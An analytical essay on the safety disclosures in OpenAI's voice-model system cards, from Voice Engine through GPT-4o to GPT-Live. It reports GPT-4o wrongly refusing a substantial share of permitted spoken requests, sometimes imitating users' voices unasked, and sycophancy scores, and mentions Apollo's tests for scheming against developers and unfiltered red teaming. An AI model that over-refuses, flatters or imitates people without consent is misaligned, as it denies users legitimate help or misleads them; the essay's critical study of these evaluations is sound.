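Seven weeks later OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice because it resembled Scarlett Johansson's. A no-go list might have flagged Sky, depending on how close a match it required, though OpenAI proposed the list for voices that customers create and may not have meant to apply it to its own. OpenAI has since introduced a consent recording for developers who want to copy a voice, but it is unclear whether it also built the list.

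OpenAI's follow-up post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), gives some of the missing technical detail. OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text. To generate speech, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result sounds like the speaker in the audio sample reading the new text. OpenAI doesn't retrain the model for each voice.

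The GPT-4o card has no comparable explanation of how that model produces sound. It doesn't mention a watermark either, although OpenAI had used one for Voice Engine only months earlier.

In the same follow-up, dated 7 June 2024, OpenAI said it planned to allow only preset voices for GPT-4o, refine the model's behaviour, adapt its text-based systems and build new classifiers. So two months before the system card, the public knew roughly what the safeguards would be, but not how well any of them worked.

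### What the GPT-4o card added

OpenAI says it built on its safety work for GPT-4 and GPT-4V and focused additional effort on audio. The most useful addition to its disclosures is a table that lists six risks and the measures against each. The table lists only post-training for speaker identification and only a filter for erotic and violent speech. The GPT-4V card also describes training and filters, but it spreads them over several sections and doesn't match measures to risks.

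OpenAI also published precision and recall for one safeguard, the voice output classifier. Those figures have the problems discussed earlier, but they separate wrong voices that the classifier missed from false alarms. The GPT-4V card gives neither figure for the filter that reads text in images. OpenAI says only that training and its refusal system together met its target of refusing 100 percent of harmful requests in a set of screenshots.

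For speech, OpenAI also began to score how the model handled requests it should answer. GPT-4o wrongly refused a substantial share of these, and OpenAI published the result even though it made the product look worse. This improved on the image card, where over-refusal appears only in comments from Be My Eyes users and in OpenAI's admission that its refusals were broad and imperfect.

OpenAI had already quoted a desired refusal for GPT-4V, so the GPT-4o card's information about ideal completions is only partly new. The new part is the voice, because OpenAI disclosed how the example answers sound as well as what kind of words they contain. It also gave an example of a hedged answer, whereas the GPT-4V card had only a flat refusal.

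Outside assessments added little information about speech. OpenAI included results from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model could scheme against its developers. METR gave an agent based on GPT-4o 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and others. Neither organisation's results cover voice copying or speaker identification. Outside red teamers did test GPT-4o's voice, but OpenAI reported their findings itself.

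### What stayed undisclosed

The card leaves out much of what another developer would need to reproduce the safeguards, or a reader to judge which of them worked.

| | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Ideal completions and alignment to "human preferences" | Which method taught which behaviour |
| Amount of data | Kinds of source and a cut-off date | Hours of audio and number of safety examples |
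| Graders | Automatic graders, people and a rule-based text classifier | The grading rules and how often graders were wrong |
| Separate effects | Scores for early and deployed versions, and for one classifier | Results with each safeguard switched off |

OpenAI later partly disclosed the algorithm. In its system card for GPT-4.5, a later text model, OpenAI (2025) says that it used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, methods "similar to those used for GPT-4o". In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind that people prefer.

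This difference matters for voice copying because a model trained only on ideal completions gets no practice at recovering from a mistake. With reinforcement learning, the model could have started copying the user's voice during training and received a low score for it. The GPT-4.5 card doesn't specify which method OpenAI used for GPT-4o's audio, so it doesn't show whether the model had this practice.

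OpenAI doesn't disclose how many hours of audio it used in pre-training or how many examples it used in safety training. The hours of audio would indicate how much it costs to build such a model, and the number of safety examples would help other developers estimate how much work it takes to teach one to refuse. If 2,000 examples were enough to improve how a model handles speaker identification, a small company could copy the safeguard, but if it took two million, most could not. OpenAI names Shutterstock as a data partner for images but doesn't name a source of speech.

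Grader errors could also change what a high score means. Suppose GPT-4o refused every request to name a speaker, but the grader misread 2 percent of those refusals as answers. The model would score 0.98, the figure OpenAI reported. If the grader instead mistook some evasive but revealing answers for refusals, the true score would be lower than 0.98.

To measure the separate effect of training, OpenAI would have needed a version of GPT-4o without the relevant refusals. It built such a version for its tests of biological risk, a "research-only" GPT-4o specially trained to answer dangerous biology questions directly. Experts and novices used either that version, the ordinary GPT-4o or only the internet. Making a similar version for speech would have taken extra work, but OpenAI had shown that it could remove refusals from this model when it considered a test important enough.

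### More detail for text in GPT-5

OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025, about a year after the card for GPT-4o. It lists a successor to the text version of GPT-4o but none to the voice model. Its tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, factual errors and deception had no spoken versions. The card therefore did little to update the 2024 voice results, even though people were still using ChatGPT by voice.

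But it does contain some of the details that OpenAI left out for speech. It names a new method of safety training, safe-completions. A model trained only to refuse decides whether a request is acceptable, while safe-completions teaches it to give the most helpful answer that OpenAI's policies allow. For example, it might explain a chemical process in general terms but leave out the quantities. OpenAI published a paper on the method and says it compared safe-completions with refusal training in controlled experiments. A comparison of this kind would have separated the causes of GPT-4o's improvement.

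OpenAI also explains how it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic (less prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily). It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward signal in training. In a test with fixed conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, with lower scores being better.

For factual errors, OpenAI compared its automatic grader with people and found that they agreed 75 percent of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to be better at spotting errors. OpenAI also published some of the grading prompts. The agreement rate is not very high, but it helps readers judge how much to trust the results. OpenAI gives no such figure for any of GPT-4o's speech graders.

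### Testing GPT-Live without filters

The GPT-Live card fills one of the gaps left in 2024. OpenAI says that internal and external red teamers attacked the model without system-level safeguards, so any resistance came from the model itself. They started with a version that had no safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it.

In principle, this could show what safety training achieved. If testers got harmful answers from the untrained version but not in later rounds, the training probably made the difference, though other changes to the model might also have helped. OpenAI says it used the early findings to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and that later rounds showed its fixes to be robust. Yet emotional reliance is the category where GPT-Live-1 did slightly worse than Advanced Voice Mode with real users' prompts. "Robust" may therefore mean that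 the specific problems testers found didn't come back, not that the overall risk had become small.

OpenAI also says that some areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation, were "policy-compliant by default". It presents this as an early finding, so "by default" probably means before any safety training. That would be a remarkable change from GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated people who hadn't asked it to.

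However, the finding depends on what OpenAI counts as safety training. GPT-4o learned to keep its assigned voice from ordinary spoken answers as well as refusals. If OpenAI trained GPT-Live the same way and classed those answers as general training, the version "with no model safety training" had already received a lot of training in keeping to one voice.

GPT-Live seems unlikely to have complied just because it was bad at copying voices, since OpenAI now sells approved developers a version that can reproduce a voice from a short recording. More plausibly, it can copy a voice it is given as its own but has learned not to copy the voices of the people it talks to.

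OpenAI doesn't say how many testers took part or how many attempts they made, although it had reported the number of people in each phase of testing for GPT-4o. This makes the claim harder to assess. As with the voice classifier's perfect score, a small test would prove little. If testers tried to obtain a cloned voice 60 times and never succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 5 percent.

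### Results that disappeared

OpenAI added harder safety tests for GPT-Live, including one built from real users' conversations, and scored each category of harm separately. But many of the voice results from 2024 have no counterpart in the new card:

- It gives no precision or recall for a voice classifier, and no score for voice cloning.
- It gives no scores for speaker identification or guesses about traits. Red teamers tested both, but OpenAI doesn't say what they found.
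- It has no comparison of GPT-Live's behaviour across accents, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with 27 sampled voices.
- It says nothing about music, for which OpenAI had given no score in 2024 either.
- It has no test of how persuasive the voice is.

Persuasion dropped out of OpenAI's disclosures partly because the company changed its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion was one of the framework's four risk categories when GPT-4o came out. By 2026 the framework tracked biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, none of which has much to do with how a voice sounds. OpenAI concluded that GPT-Live couldn't plausibly reach the "High" level in any of them without help from another model.

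OpenAI may have had a good reason to shift its attention to self-harm, but it could still have reported the cloning results in a single line. After two years of Advanced Voice Mode, it knew how people used a spoken chatbot, and a bad answer to someone thinking about suicide can do far more damage than a wrong guess about an accent. If its testers found few problems with cloning, it made sense to focus more on self-harm.

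The change also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from telling whether GPT-Live is better or worse than GPT-4o at refusing to name a speaker. OpenAI could have made this comparison possible by running the old test on GPT-Live, just as it ran its new tests of harmful content on both GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode.

### What developers learned

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live-1's release to developers in September 2026 includes many performance results but no safety results. It reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier voice model, on a test of how well a system handles pauses and interruptions. It even gives the number of tasks, 97, in a test of spoken banking support.

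The GPT-Live card can't fully make up for this, because OpenAI tested the models as they worked in ChatGPT, where they pass difficult questions to other OpenAI models. Developers may connect GPT-Live-1 to another company's model instead. That model's answers won't benefit from OpenAI's safety training, and the card's scores don't show how safe the combination is.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI published no performance results when it gave developers the next version, GPT-Live-1.1, in November, but the model's technical documentation compares its safety with that of GPT-Live-1. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum that many of the available voices weren't documented on the company's developer site or available to try there.

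The update for ChatGPT has its own system card in OpenAI's list of safety publications. OpenAI's report of declines in that version is useful because users would otherwise tend to assume that a newer version was safer.

### Is the secrecy justified?

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding details such as the model's size, data and training method because of competition and the safety implications of large models. Both reasons apply to some of what the voice cards omit.

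A rival could use the hours of audio and the network's design to build a similar product more cheaply. Someone trying to copy a voice would benefit from knowing exactly how much difference in sound triggers the classifier. OpenAI can reasonably withhold these details, and readers don't need them to judge whether the safeguards work.

The reasons for withholding information are much weaker for the number of prompts in a test, the error rate of a grader or the share of cloning attempts that succeeded. None of these would help a competitor much. Attackers could use a success rate to judge whether an attempt is worthwhile, but OpenAI has published information that is more useful to them. It reported in the GPT-4o card that background noise and interruptions weakened the model's safety.

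OpenAI's own disclosures also undermine a general defence of secrecy. It named the training algorithm for GPT-4V, the accuracy of a grader for GPT-5 and the number of tasks in a banking test for GPT-Live-1. It also measured the effects of separate filters for its image generators. It has not published these kinds of detail together for voice.

Bad publicity may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI volunteered the recording of GPT-4o imitating a tester, but a company that gets alarming headlines for describing one fault may say less about the next. Critics of system cards that disclose little should therefore give OpenAI credit for its admissions, including the declines it reported for GPT-Live-1.1.

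Another complaint is that a system card may not describe the product people use. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI's published data for o1, a model trained to reason before answering, didn't reflect the version it released. He also suspects that the company may not have run many of the important tests on that version. The problem is less serious for GPT-4o's voice, because red teamers used near-final versions in the iPhone app. But OpenAI kept changing the models behind Advanced Voice Mode, so the August 2024 scores described the product less accurately with each update.

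OpenAI also published the GPT-4o card late for text users, 87 days after the text release. In its defense, the card was mainly about voice, which only a small group of alpha testers had by then. OpenAI also says that it found no text or image risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, and that it ran a final set of tests for severe risks before launch.

However, the most worrying result in those tests was for written persuasion, which raised GPT-4o's overall risk rating to medium, while its voice rated low. Its articles and chat conversations were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons. METR and Apollo also assessed the model after its text release, when people were already using it.

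A medium rating still allowed OpenAI to release GPT-4o, so publishing the rating in May probably wouldn't have changed the decision. But users and researchers would have known about it sooner. OpenAI didn't need to wait for the voice tests, because it could have published a system card for text and images on the day of the release and added the voice results in August.
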